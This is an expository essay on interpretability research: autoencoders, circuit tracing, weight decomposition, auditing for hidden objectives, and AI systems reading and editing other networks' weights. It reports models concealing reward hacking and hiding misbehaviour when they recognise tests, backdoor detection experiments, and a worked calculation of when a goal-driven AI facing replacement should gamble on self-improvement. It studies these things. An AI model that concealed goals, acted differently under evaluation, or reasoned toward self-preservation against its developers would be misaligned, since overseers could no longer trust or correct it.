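A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a list of features, most of which are zero at any moment. It computes

f = ReLU(E x + b)
x' = D f

where x is the layer's activations, f is the list of feature strengths and x' is an attempt to rebuild x. The list f is usually much longer than x, and each column of D is the direction of one feature, with length 1. Training adjusts E, b and D to reduce

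|x − x'|² + λ Σ fᵢ

so the features have to rebuild the activations while staying few and weak. The number λ sets how heavily training penalises active features.

This penalty can produce features that the network doesn't use. In the layer that stores three concepts as arrows 120 degrees apart, the first two concepts together give the point (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder with one feature per concept describes this point with two features of strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ. If it has a spare feature, training can align that feature with (0.5, 0.87), which has length 1. One feature of strength 1 then describes the point, and the penalty falls to λ. The new feature represents a pair of concepts that the network stores separately.

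Autoencoders also lose information. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features replaced the activations of a single layer of GPT-4. With this change, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as it would have after 10% of its pretraining. The autoencoder's features don't capture whatever it failed to rebuild, which could include a goal.

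Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says he learned little in the first half of that year, when the team was trying to reconstruct activations more accurately. When the team then tried autoencoders on practical tasks, they were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. But simpler tools, such as linear probes and steering vectors, did better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

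This is probably because a probe trained on labelled examples can use whatever direction works best, while an autoencoder is limited to the features it learned. The result suggests that developers could use autoencoders to look for unwanted goals nobody has identified, and simpler tools to detect or steer skills they have already identified.

### Circuit tracing

A list of features shows what a layer represents, but extracting a skill also requires knowing how some features produce others. Circuit tracing uses transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input, so each feature stands for a step in the computation. In the version Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, a feature can also help predict the outputs of later layers. Researchers run the model on one prompt, estimate how much each feature contributed to each later feature,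 and draw the results as an attribution graph.

These estimates can be badly wrong for attention, which decides how much each earlier word contributes to the current one. A function called softmax converts the words' scores into shares that add up to 1. If two words have scores of 8 and 0, the first gets a share of 0.9997. One common estimate of a score's contribution multiplies the score by the rate at which the share changes, which here gives 8 × 0.00034, or about 0.003. But setting the score to zero would cut the share to 0.5. The estimate is far too small because the share barely responds to small changes in the score when the score is near 8.

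*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) credits Ameisen's method with finding circuits for a variety of behaviours in production models. It also says that the method doesn't fully explain where attention goes, and that the connections it finds between features are noisy when researchers describe them for all prompts at once. Researchers therefore have to trace each prompt separately. A skill covers an unlimited number of prompts, so even many clean graphs wouldn't show that researchers had found every part of the model the skill uses.

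An attribution graph also can't compute an answer without the original model. Bushnaq and colleagues, who draw such graphs in their own work, note that a graph records how strongly one part of the model influenced another but not the rule that connects them.

Asking a model how it does a task is no substitute for examining its internals. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues recall an earlier finding by Anthropic's researchers that a language model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it reached the sum.

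### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a network's original weights into simpler pieces, whereas autoencoders and transcoders replace part of the network with a different kind of network. Two methods for doing this decomposition appeared in 2025, and Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire and elsewhere extended them in 2026 to a small but complete language model.

They write each grid of weights W as a sum of pieces, plus a small remainder Δ:

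W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece measures how far the activations extend along one direction, V, and outputs another direction, U, multiplied by that amount. For example, if V is (1, 0) and U is (0, 2), the piece turns the activations (3, 4) into (0, 6). A grid can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

A separate network predicts each piece's importance for each word of the input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers should be able to weaken or delete a piece rated 0 without changing the model's output. Training rewards decompositions in which few pieces are important at a time.

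The researchers require this to hold for every combination of unimportant pieces, not just when deleting all of them at once. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Deleting both changes nothing, so both would be unimportant under a weaker test. Deleting only one changes the output by 5, so both would be important under the stricter test.

Without the stricter test, someone could invent a decomposition by making up a piece for each training text that produces the right output for that text, and calling it unimportant for all others. These pieces would reproduce the model's behaviour on the training data without showing how the model works. The stricter test rules this out by running each piece with varying amounts of the others still present, because invented pieces would interfere with one another. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the method tests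 random ones and also searches for those that damage the output most.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a model with 67 million weights. The method ended up with about 10,000 pieces in use, and an average of 205 of them, or 2.1%, mattered for any one word or part of a word. Many pieces had roles a person could recognise. Some spanned several attention heads, so researchers who study one head at a time would miss them.

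The table shows how well the model predicted text with different sets of pieces. The last column gives the share of pretraining after which the original model predicted text equally well.

| Pieces kept | Prediction error | Equivalent share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
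| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The pieces that the method labels unimportant therefore still have a considerable combined effect on the model's output. A deliberate search for harmful deletions found more damaging ones. The model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.83 on a standard measure after 20 steps of the search, and by 40.2 after 320 steps. So removing some sets of these pieces wrecks the output.

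Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to survive every such attack, since an attacker can exploit faint interference that has no role in normal use. They suggest requiring only that it survive the deletions people are likely to make. That standard seems reasonable for studying how a model closes brackets, but it's less reassuring to someone looking for a hidden goal, because a mechanism that matters only under rare conditions might look just like faint interference.

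Parameter decomposition comes closer than circuit tracing to giving developers something they can reuse, because any combination of the pieces it produces is a set of weights they can run. If the decomposition passes the stricter test, combining the pieces needed for two examples should give weights that still handle both. A developer could in principle collect the pieces needed for many examples of a skill until new examples added no more. However, the collection might contain most of the network, and it would run only in a model with the same layout and coordinates.

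The researchers also edited the model by hand. They found a piece that was active where the model completes emoticons such as ":)", and redirected its output so that the model would write "o" instead. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better and disturbed other text less. With 10 examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects than the manual edit near the emoticon and more elsewhere. The researchers chose this case because few pieces seemed to be involved, so it probably overstates how easy other edits would be. Someone who has labelled examples has little reason to edit by hand yet, but a developer who wants to change a model's goal may have no examples of it.

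### Networks with few connections

OpenAI's approach is to train a network that is easier to read. Gao and colleagues trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each grid to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero, so each neuron had only a few input and output connections.

The researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still worked when they froze everything else at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction error. They were sufficient for the tasks and also necessary, since deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the network alone severely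 damaged performance on its task.

The circuit for quotation marks has just 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where the model predicts the closing mark.

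This is the clearest success here at finding a skill's parts, but even in a network built to be readable, the parts of a simple skill aren't clearly reserved for it. Gao and colleagues report that the main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. The other 32 could serve other purposes. Some of these components respond to only one thing across all the training text, but others don't. In a larger circuit, which counts nested brackets, six components have 283 connections to the rest of the network.

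The bracket circuit shows a different kind of reuse, in which knowledge of one network predicts a weakness in others and no weights are moved. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100, so the model should treat a long nested list as a flat one. The researchers correctly predicted that long lists would make the model close too few brackets. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

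Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match leading models. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both ability and readability, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A researcher needed about a day to interpret each of the three circuits they studied in detail, even though the tasks were among the simplest a language model performs.

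A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. But one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute something different to each, so explaining its role in one circuit doesn't show that it has no other use.

Gao and colleagues also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar change to a signal for colons had a weaker effect. These are preliminary results on tiny models, but they suggest that developers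 could save compute by training a sparse model to match a leading model only on a narrow subject. Gao and colleagues name deception and goal-seeking as candidates. The training would have to cover the situations in which such a goal appears, which developers may not know.

### Comparing versions and auditing models

Model diffing compares a model with an earlier version of itself, as Shone and Dunlap did with single neurons. An investigator then has to explain only what changed rather than the whole network.

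In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested a simple form of this on 33 models fine-tuned for particular purposes. Some treated false facts about baking as true, some gave risky financial advice, and one expressed a love of cats after training on lists of numbers. The method runs each model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 unrelated web texts and records the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens. The difference between the two versions' average activations gives a direction for each token position.

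The researchers can read this direction in two ways. They can insert it into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, and see which word comes out. They can also add a large multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model writes. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the cat-loving model wrote about a cosy cat coffee.

An AI agent based on GPT-5 then used these readings to guess the purpose of each model's fine-tuning. It identified the broad purpose of 91% of the models after asking the two versions five questions, and of 82% from the readings alone. The best agent without the readings managed only 39%, even with 50 questions. The GPT-5 agent did less well on details, giving a largely complete description of only 30% of the models. The method also seemed to work when the earlier version was the base model from before any chat training, which helps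 a developer who doesn't have a more recent copy.

The results depend heavily on how narrow the fine-tuning was. When every example concerns the same subject, a model can reduce its errors by always representing that subject, even on unrelated text. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along the direction with those from the model before fine-tuning. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning examples and, in two of three models, better on ordinary text.

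Broad training, such as the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot, left little or no readable trace. Adding ordinary text to the fine-tuning data also hid the purpose. When half the data was ordinary text, the agents on average identified at most the general subject. A goal that emerged during long and varied training would probably be much harder to find than the ones in this experiment. Even a successful reading identifies a subject without locating the weights responsible for it.

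In an auditing game, one team gives a model a flaw and another tries to find it. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger's summary of Olah's thinking as Hubinger understands it, describes an early version. One researcher might alter an image model so that it labels any picture with both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another would have to find the flaw by looking inside the network, without seeing its mistakes.

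In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether teams could discover a language model's hidden objective. They trained the model to exploit known errors in the system that scores answers during reinforcement learning, and to conceal this. Three of four teams discovered the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing answers. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not discover it.

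The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so the game doesn't show that the weights alone would have been enough. The game also ended when a team named the objective. A developer would still have to remove that objective and show that the model kept its skills.

### A workspace inside language models

In July 2026, Anthropic published a way to read some of what a model is working on but hasn't written. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. For each layer they calculate

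J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

over a thousand texts and many positions in each. Multiplying a layer's activations by J, and then by the weights that normally turn final activations into words, gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that the activations tend to make the model say, now or later.

Averaging matters because a direction's effect on a word can vary with context. If a nudge along the direction raises the score of "seven" by 3 in one context and lowers it by 3 in another, the average is zero. A direction gets a high average only if it makes the word more likely across many contexts.

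In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven", though neither appeared in the model's output. The paper compares this with the human brain, where most processing is invisible to us but we can describe and deliberately use a few thoughts.

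The lens captures at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activity, but that part has a large effect on what the model reports. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, then swapped its choice for another. They also split their representation of each concept into the small part the lens picks out and the much larger remainder. Swapping the small part put the new choice among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder.

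Some abilities don't depend on this workspace. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who commented on the work, describe an experiment in which researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. The model then identified the passage as French and gave the franc as the country's old currency, but it still continued the passage in Spanish.

If a donor's goal works like a destination that it deliberately reasons about, the lens might show the goal, and deleting the relevant words might change the donor's plans. But a goal made up of habits could keep operating outside the workspace, as the Spanish did. The lens has found signs of deliberate misbehaviour, such as "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. In another test, the researchers deleted representations such as "fake" and "fictional", which the model used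 when it recognised an evaluation, and the model then showed some bad behaviour that it had otherwise concealed.

The lens is much less suited to showing that a part serves only one purpose. The workspace is useful to the model because many circuits read from it and write to it. For example, the same direction for "French" affects the model's choice of greeting, currency and language label. Deleting a concept from the workspace would remove it from every skill that uses it, including skills meant to be kept.

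The lens also works best for concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. In his part of the commentary, Nanda reports that he replicated the main findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He expects the lens to be moderately useful for auditing, mainly as a source of ideas to test. He also expects many false positives and doesn't think it will reliably reveal everything important that a model is doing.

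### The pragmatic turn

By the end of 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had stopped aiming for a nearly complete understanding of networks. In the talk explaining the change, he uses the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seemed to show no misalignment in Anthropic's tests because it had recognised that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. That largely stopped the model from treating the tests as tests, so the researchers could measure its behaviour again without needing to understand how it had recognised them.

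Nanda argues that researchers can easily fool themselves when their only measure is how well a method explains a network. His team now starts from a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then chooses a task on today's models that is a fair stand-in for it. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but they aim to check after about two weeks whether they have found anything that helps with such a task. He thinks the hope of proving that a model contains no deception is too narrow to justify the whole field. Other work is also useful, such as finding out whether a model that planted a security flaw was malicious or just confused.

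Bushnaq and colleagues make the best recent case for continuing with full reverse engineering, though they don't present it as a reply to Nanda. They want explanations of individual behaviours to combine into an account of the whole network. A method that finds only what works on the tested cases gives little basis for predicting the model's behaviour on others. They also think knowing which weights do what should allow precise changes to a model when nobody has the examples needed to fine-tune it.

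For extraction, the disagreement is about whether a developer knows what to look for. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish reverse engineering, in which researchers start from a network's parts and work out what they do, from methods in which they start with a concept and look for the parts that represent it. If a developer suspects a particular disposition, the second approach takes less effort and often works better, but it can't find a goal that nobody has thought of. Success on a practical task also can't show that a transplanted part does nothing else, because the task covers only the situations that someone chose to test.

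This is a good reason to continue with full reverse engineering, but it doesn't mean the work is close to succeeding. The most complete attempt so far leaves much of a 67-million-weight model unexplained. A developer with a suspect model today would do better to follow Nanda's approach and treat a clean result as evidence only about the dispositions they tested for.

### Microscope AI

Olah has suggested avoiding the transfer altogether, an approach he calls microscope AI. In Hubinger's account, developers would train a network to make predictions, study what it had learned and use that knowledge themselves, without ever letting the network act. Olah contrasts using Google Translate with having access to everything it has implicitly learned about language. That access would teach people something even if they never used Google Translate again.

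This puts the skill in the most portable form, knowledge that people can write down. It also makes missing parts less dangerous, because the donor isn't running and people can check each claim before they use it. But it requires very good tools. Olah imagined something like a decompiler that would turn a network into readable code as long as the Linux kernel. He thought networks would become easier to read up to about human level, as their concepts became clearer, and harder to read beyond that, as their concepts became alien. He also doubted that microscopes could compete with systems that act, although a group of developers with a large lead might rely on them for a while.

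Chess is one of the few areas where researchers have tested whether people can learn concepts found inside a model. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without human games, so it may have learned concepts that even the best players don't know. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such concepts in its activations. They kept only those that another network could learn from example positions and that went beyond what human games contain. They then tested four leading grandmasters on positions that illustrated these concepts and showed them AlphaZero's choices. All four grandmasters did better when tested again on new positions.

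Four players are too few to give a reliable estimate of the benefit, and practice with unusual positions may account for some of it. Solving more of these puzzles also doesn't necessarily mean winning more games. Before the grandmasters saw any concepts, the researchers had discarded those that the other network couldn't learn, so the result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire. The players learned from examples of good moves, so the study was partly distillation with human students, though looking inside the network helped the researchers choose what to teach.

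A more general objection to microscope AI is that a network is useful because it can do things that people don't know how to write down. If people understood all of it, they could replace it with ordinary software. So as long as the network remains useful, people don't understand some part of it, and that part could contain an unwanted goal.

One reply is that people could prove something about a network without understanding it. A program could check every part of the network, readable or not, and produce a proof that the network always has some property. People would need to understand only the program that verifies the proof. But someone would first have to state the property exactly, and nobody has formally defined what it means for a network to have no hidden goal.

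Another reply is to accept the objection and discard whatever people can't understand. What remains might still be very useful if the network is a model of how the world works, since science has often compressed complicated behaviour into theories that people can learn. It would be much less useful if the network is valuable for choosing actions. In Go, for example, the rules fit on a page, but the best play goes far beyond what people understand. A developer might therefore get most of a donor's knowledge of proteins this way, but only some good advice from its skill at running long projects.

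## When an AI system reads another model's weights

A network that people can't understand might still be readable to another AI system. On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, which gives evidence that this is already true of some very small networks. The paper reports that GPT-6 Astra, a leading language model from OpenAI, can tell what a small network does from its weights, repair it, and write new networks without training them. An AI that could do the same with a large donor might find a boundary between the donor's skills and its goals that engineers can't see.

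### Reading, repairing and writing small networks

In the simplest test in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026), researchers pasted a network's 17,253 weights into a prompt as rows of numbers and asked Astra which game the network played. Astra had no tools, couldn't run the network, and had no list of games to choose from. It named the right game for all four networks (Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway). It also worked out whether each of three image-generating networks drew circles, squares or triangles, though it mistook the filled shapes for outlines.

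For the repair, the researchers chose a network that drives a simulated car into a ramp, where the car stalls. They gave Astra the network's 171,664 weights and a recording of one failure. Astra changed 3.5% of the weights, about 6,000, in a single reply. The car then backed up, jumped the obstacle and reached its target in all 1,024 test runs.

Astra had to write a network using the rules and source code of a simple game, starting from a network whose weights were all zero. It had no data, no training and no practice games. The table compares its scores with those of networks that the researchers trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

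| Game | Written by Astra | PPO, 100 million steps | PPO, 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 15.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 5.6 | 88.9 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 25.8 | 55.2 |

With longer training, the networks outscored Astra in two of the three games, and they were probably weak baselines. Another team's carefully tuned PPO scored 679.3 on Breakout, though that team may have counted points differently.

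That comparison comes from Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London, who spent three days repeating and extending the experiments. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that three Breakout networks written by Astra scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra's Asterix networks did slightly better than MIT's, and its Seaquest networks did about half as well. The group also invented two variants of Breakout, one mirrored and one upside down, and asked Astra to write networks for them. These networks averaged 515, while Astra's network for ordinary Breakout scored almost nothing on the variants. Astra was evidently working from the game's code rather than recalling a network it had seen.

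### The edit to Qwen

In the MIT result that drew the most attention, Astra changed 0.016% of the roughly 800 million weights in a real language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Most of this gain came from repairing a fault rather than transferring mathematical skill.

The fault was looping, in which Qwen repeated itself, often until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report on the study, says this happened in 85 of the first 96 test answers. Takehi and colleagues let Astra use Python and run Qwen on up to 50 batches of practice problems, and the prompt mentioned looping as a possible cause. Astra wrote pairs of short texts, with and without repetition, and used them to find a direction in the activations that was associated with looping. It then subtracted that direction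 from 64 columns of output weights in each of two layers. Each column has 1,024 weights, so the edit covered 131,072 weights in total.

In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show that this edit is a form of activation steering. A layer's output y is the sum of its columns, each multiplied by one activation aⱼ. Subtracting cⱼ times the direction d from column j gives

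y' = y − (Σ cⱼaⱼ) d

so the edit pushes the output along d by an amount that depends on the current activations. If two edited columns both have c = 0.5 and their activations are 2 and 4, the layer subtracts 3d.

The scores also suggest that Qwen already had the skill. Before the edit, 93% of its answers ran to the limit and 7.9% of all answers were correct, so it was right about as often as it finished, though it may have finished mainly the easier problems. After the edit, 33.1% ran to the limit. Qwen's score for following instructions also rose, from 21.0% to 62.3%, which fixing a general fault would explain more easily than new mathematical skill would. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, the score on MATH-500 rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. According to IT之家, the MIT team concluded that the method can remove obstacles to an ability but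 won't necessarily create the ability.

Kundu repeated the Qwen experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which raised the maths score from 6.7% to 58.1%. Claude edited the model's output instead of the looping direction, partly by shrinking the scores from which Qwen chooses its next token. If two tokens have scores of 4 and 2, the model picks them 88% and 12% of the time. Halving both scores changes this to 73% and 27%, so a model stuck in a loop is more likely to leave it. Raising the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choices are, has the same effect. This change alone raised the maths score to 20.9–22.1%, about a third of the total gain, and accounted for nearly all of the gain in following instructions. As with Astra, no edit helped Gemma.

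Two such different edits both succeeded, so a better score is weak evidence of what the editor understood. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) similarly points out that an AI may have found a successful edit by searching rather than by understanding the network.

Critics also objected to the word "natively" in the MIT post's title. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) counts only three experiments in which Astra read raw weights without Python, on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. Honnibal thinks the Qwen result shows an AI doing what a human engineer could do. Neel Nanda took a similar view, calling Astra surprisingly capable at old-school interpretability research. The objection matters less for extraction than for the post's title, because a developer with a suspect donor wouldn't mind whether an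 AI found the skill by reading the weights directly or by writing programs, as long as it found the right parts.

### Reading the input layer

Astra's success at naming games depended a lot on how the researchers set up the networks. Each network's input is a 10 × 10 grid with five labeled channels, such as "agent" and "moving objects". Each of the 500 inputs has 32 weights, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights, or 93%, apply to a known kind of object in a known square.

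Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, shows that three lines of Python turn these weights into a picture. For each input, they compute

strength = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²)

and plot the result on the grid. Breakout's paddle appears as a line along the bottom and Pac-Man's maze as a maze. The picture comes from the way training works. The gradient for a weight is its input multiplied by an error signal, so if nothing ever appears in a square, the input is always zero and the weights keep their small starting values.

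To test whether Astra could read more than this picture, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games outside the original experiment. In Whac-A-Mole, the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action that normally does nothing. Astra found all nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but wrongly described the player as catching moles by stepping on them. In a reversed Space Invaders, the player is an asteroid falling towards a ship that shoots at it. Astra described the layout almost perfectly, but never reported that the ship fired the bullets and misidentified the game as Frogger.

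Astra did better in one of three runs on the third game, a shooter in which the player stays on the middle row and the "up" and "down" actions fire. It noticed that those actions had strong weights even though the player never moved up or down, and inferred that they must be shots. This is real reasoning about a mechanism, though Astra gave the inference only 64% confidence and missed it in the other two runs.

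Kundu removed the layout altogether by using Atari networks that read the console's 128 bytes of memory. Claude still named three of the four games, in 14 of 20 attempts, though public lists show which byte holds which object in many of these games. It was worse at identifying a network's training data. It answered "English" in all 15 runs with small text models, although their training texts were Python code, Japanese in Roman letters, and English. It recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained, so it wasn't guessing about everything.

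According to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, a model reads another model's weights by doing local arithmetic and applying prior expectations, with little tracing of how signals pass through the network. Larger networks are also harder to read. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites an experiment in which Astra, without tools, reliably read networks of 353 weights but did worse with 3,457. Its success with 17,253 weights probably depended on the labelled grid.

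### Networks that are really programs

The clearest case of an AI reading a whole skill out of weights also comes from the Turing group. The researchers gave Astra's Breakout network to Claude Opus 5.5 and to Astra, working separately, and asked each to translate it into Python. They let the models analyse the weights with code but told them not to run the network or the game. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both models also found the same method in the weights. The network ignores the bricks; two neurons track which way the ball is moving, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

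This is extraction by reading, the most ambitious way to get a capability out of a donor model, and it made the original network unnecessary. But Astra had written that network as a program. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and many of those are in the hundreds, so the neurons work as on/off switches. A network trained with PPO uses nearly all of its weights, and their median size is 0.08. Nobody in the Turing study translated a trained network in this way.

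Writing weights seems to have the same limit. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task for which nobody can write down good rules. Its networks averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 82% for matching each image to the average image of each digit and 97% for a trained network. Earlier models could write a good game strategy in Python about a generation before they could write it as weights, which also suggests that the new ability is mostly translation.

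Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, tested this on 20 unpublished families of games. Networks written by the best model succeeded in 56% of attempts at new levels, while Python programs written by the four strongest models succeeded in 97–100%. Random changes to the written networks, no larger than the first step of ordinary training, removed most of their success. A skill that an AI wrote into a recipient model this way could therefore disappear as soon as anyone trained the recipient further.

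Some evidence comes from architectures closer to language models. *Mixed Signals* (2026) mentions an experiment in which Claude set every weight of small transformers by hand for ten algorithmic tasks. Again, a person could write a program for each task, and none requires knowledge hidden in a donor model.

### Looking for dispositions

A few of these experiments did test for dispositions. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra pairs of small Gemma models, one fine-tuned to be honest and the other to flatter its users. Astra failed to identify the flattering model in all four attempts when it used Python to analyse the weights. It succeeded with all three pairs once it could write prompts and see which words the models attended to while reading them.

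In Kundu's version, Claude picked the flattering model in all six attempts, two for each of three pairs, using only the weights and the models' vocabulary. A consistent rule unrelated to flattery, such as picking the model with the larger changes, would have a one-in-eight chance of getting all three pairs right.

Goworek and colleagues set a harder test, because Astra could only read the weight files and could not run any code. It had to identify which of two nearly identical language models, each with 190 million weights, had learned to write gibberish whenever a trigger word appeared. When the researchers mixed the bad examples in throughout training, Astra found the poisoned model in 10 of 10 runs. It based its answer on some very rare tokens that training appeared to have changed. Astra took these tokens for the trigger, but the changes probably came from the gibberish. When the researchers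 added the bad examples after the rest of training, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs, and random guessing would do at least that well 17% of the time.

Another experiment used four adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. Two were harmless (one made the model talk as if to a child, the other made it help gloomily), and two were malicious (one made it lie constantly, the other made it run a scam). Astra picked the malicious adapter from a pair in 23 of 32 runs. Guessing would do at least this well about 1% of the time if the runs were independent, but they weren't, because they all used the same four adapters. When the malicious adapter changed the model's behavior only after a trigger, for example by making it insert harmful links, Astra did no better than chance. Astra did not work out what the malicious model would do in any of these experiments.

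An AI can sometimes tell that one of two models is suspicious, but someone extracting a skill needs to know which weights to leave out. An auditor who can't identify the bad behaviour can hardly locate it in the weights. The behaviours tested were all dispositions that researchers had deliberately trained into small models, usually with a clean model for comparison, and none was a long-term goal.

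### The distance to a large donor

The experiments reported so far didn't move a skill from one trained network into another. A clean extraction requires finding all the parts of a skill, showing that they serve nothing else, and putting them in a usable form. The translated Breakout network does well by this standard, but it was a program to begin with. The Qwen edit changed a real language model, but the experiment didn't show what else the edited weights do. The published scores cover maths and following instructions, so they don't show whether the edit also affected Qwen's honesty or its refusals. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for this kind of work, finds that language models still lack the precision to repair networks without causing other damage.

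An AI system reading weights without tools would need about 2.6 tokens per weight, even in the most compact format Kundu recommends. At that rate, Qwen3.5-0.8B would take about 2.1 billion tokens, and reading it once would cost about $8,400 at the price he paid. Reading a donor with a trillion weights once would cost more than $10 million, and the reader would still have to remember what it had read. Any serious attempt will use tools, as Astra did with Qwen, and will face the same problems as human researchers who use them.

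Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* reports that the edited models are thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told the newspaper that Astra probably learned these skills from earlier experiments by people, and that a full understanding of leading models is a long way off.

### Why an AI might choose not to improve itself

If AI systems can't read large networks either, that affects whether they have reason to improve themselves. Many predictions about advanced AI assume that a capable system would make itself smarter, and that the smarter version would do the same. The legal scholar Peter Salib disputes this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024).

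1. An AI that could improve itself would have goals, and would judge its options by how well they serve those goals.
2. The AI acquired its goals in training, and they are spread across its weights.
3. It therefore can't reliably copy them into a stronger successor.
4. A stronger successor with different goals could threaten the original AI, much as people fear that a misaligned AI could threaten them.
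5. So the AI has reason to hold back.

A heavily retrained version of the same AI counts as a successor here, since retraining could change its goals too. An AI that knows exactly how to build something smarter might still decide against it, for the same reason that some people want companies to stop building smarter AI.

How strong the reason is depends on the odds. Suppose an AI has a probability p of achieving its goal as it is. A stronger version would achieve whatever it aimed at with probability s, and the original goal would survive the change with probability q. If a successor with another goal is worth nothing to the original, the AI should improve itself only when

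q × s > p

With p at 0.3 and s at 0.9, the gamble is worth taking only if the goal has more than a one in three chance of surviving. If the AI is already doing well, with p at 0.6, that chance must be better than two in three. If its position is nearly hopeless, with p at 0.05, it should accept the gamble at anything above about 6%. So Salib's reasoning applies best to a system that is secure and fairly successful, and worst to one that expects its developers to replace it next month.

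The evidence on reading weights bears directly only on premise 3, and for now it supports that premise. Astra can't describe the behaviour of a small adapter that always lies, so it's hard to believe that it could find its own goals, which would be spread over a network thousands of times larger, and write them into an even larger one. But the AI may not have to read its goals to pass them on. It could train a successor to imitate it and then test the result, as developers do. However, a good imitation may still generalise differently, and a successor smarter than the AI could recognise that it was being tested.

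### Absorbing a rival's abilities

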